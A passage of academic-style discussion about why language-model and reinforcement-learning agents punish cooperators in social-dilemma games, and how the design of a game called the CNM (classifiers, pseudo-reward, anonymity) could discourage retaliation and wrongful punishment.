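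One explanation for antisocial punishment in humans is that free-riders who have been fined take revenge on the people they suspect, who are usually high contributors. Retaliation doesn't explain all such behaviour in language models, because some of the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* punished high contributors more in the first round, before they could have been punished themselves. The pattern was uneven across model sizes, so it's hard to say what caused it.

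The clearest counterpart among reinforcement learners is the wrongful punishment in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, which never entirely disappeared from populations with third-party punishment. Random exploration can't fully explain why it persisted, because populations with only direct punishment had the same minimum rate of random choices and stopped punishing cooperators. Revenge can't explain it either, because an agent deciding whether to punish saw only how the two players had just treated each other and had no information about who had previously punished it.

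Dasgupta and Musolesi also mention a more calculated motive for punishing cooperators, taken from earlier research. If agents choose partners by reputation, an agent may punish a cooperator it competes with to damage that cooperator's reputation. Agents in their own simulation have no reason to do this, because punishing a cooperator lowers the punisher's reputation and leaves the target's unchanged.

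Retaliation is possible in the CNM games but untested. Agents have a memory, so once a victim can move again, it could zap the agent that hit it. A CNM agent would lose pseudo-reward for retaliating against a punisher with an approved colour. An agent without the pseudo-reward would not face this penalty, and its retaliation would be recorded publicly as disapproval of a hard-working planter. Retaliation could therefore make punishment less attractive and give the classifiers false labels.

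An environment can discourage wrongful punishment by taking points from the punisher, as in the poisonous berry game, where agents quickly learned not to hit unmarked targets. This method, like Dasgupta and Musolesi's reputation penalty for punishing cooperators, works only if the environment can identify which targets are guilty. In the CNM, the equivalent penalty comes from the classifier, so it protects cooperators only if the group's norm already favors cooperation. If the classifier has learned to label cooperation as wrong, the penalty protects free-riders instead.

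Keeping punishers anonymous would make revenge harder. This would be easy in the CNM, since its classifiers don't use the names in the record. But without names, nobody could give less weight to agents that zap insincerely or identify those that never punish.
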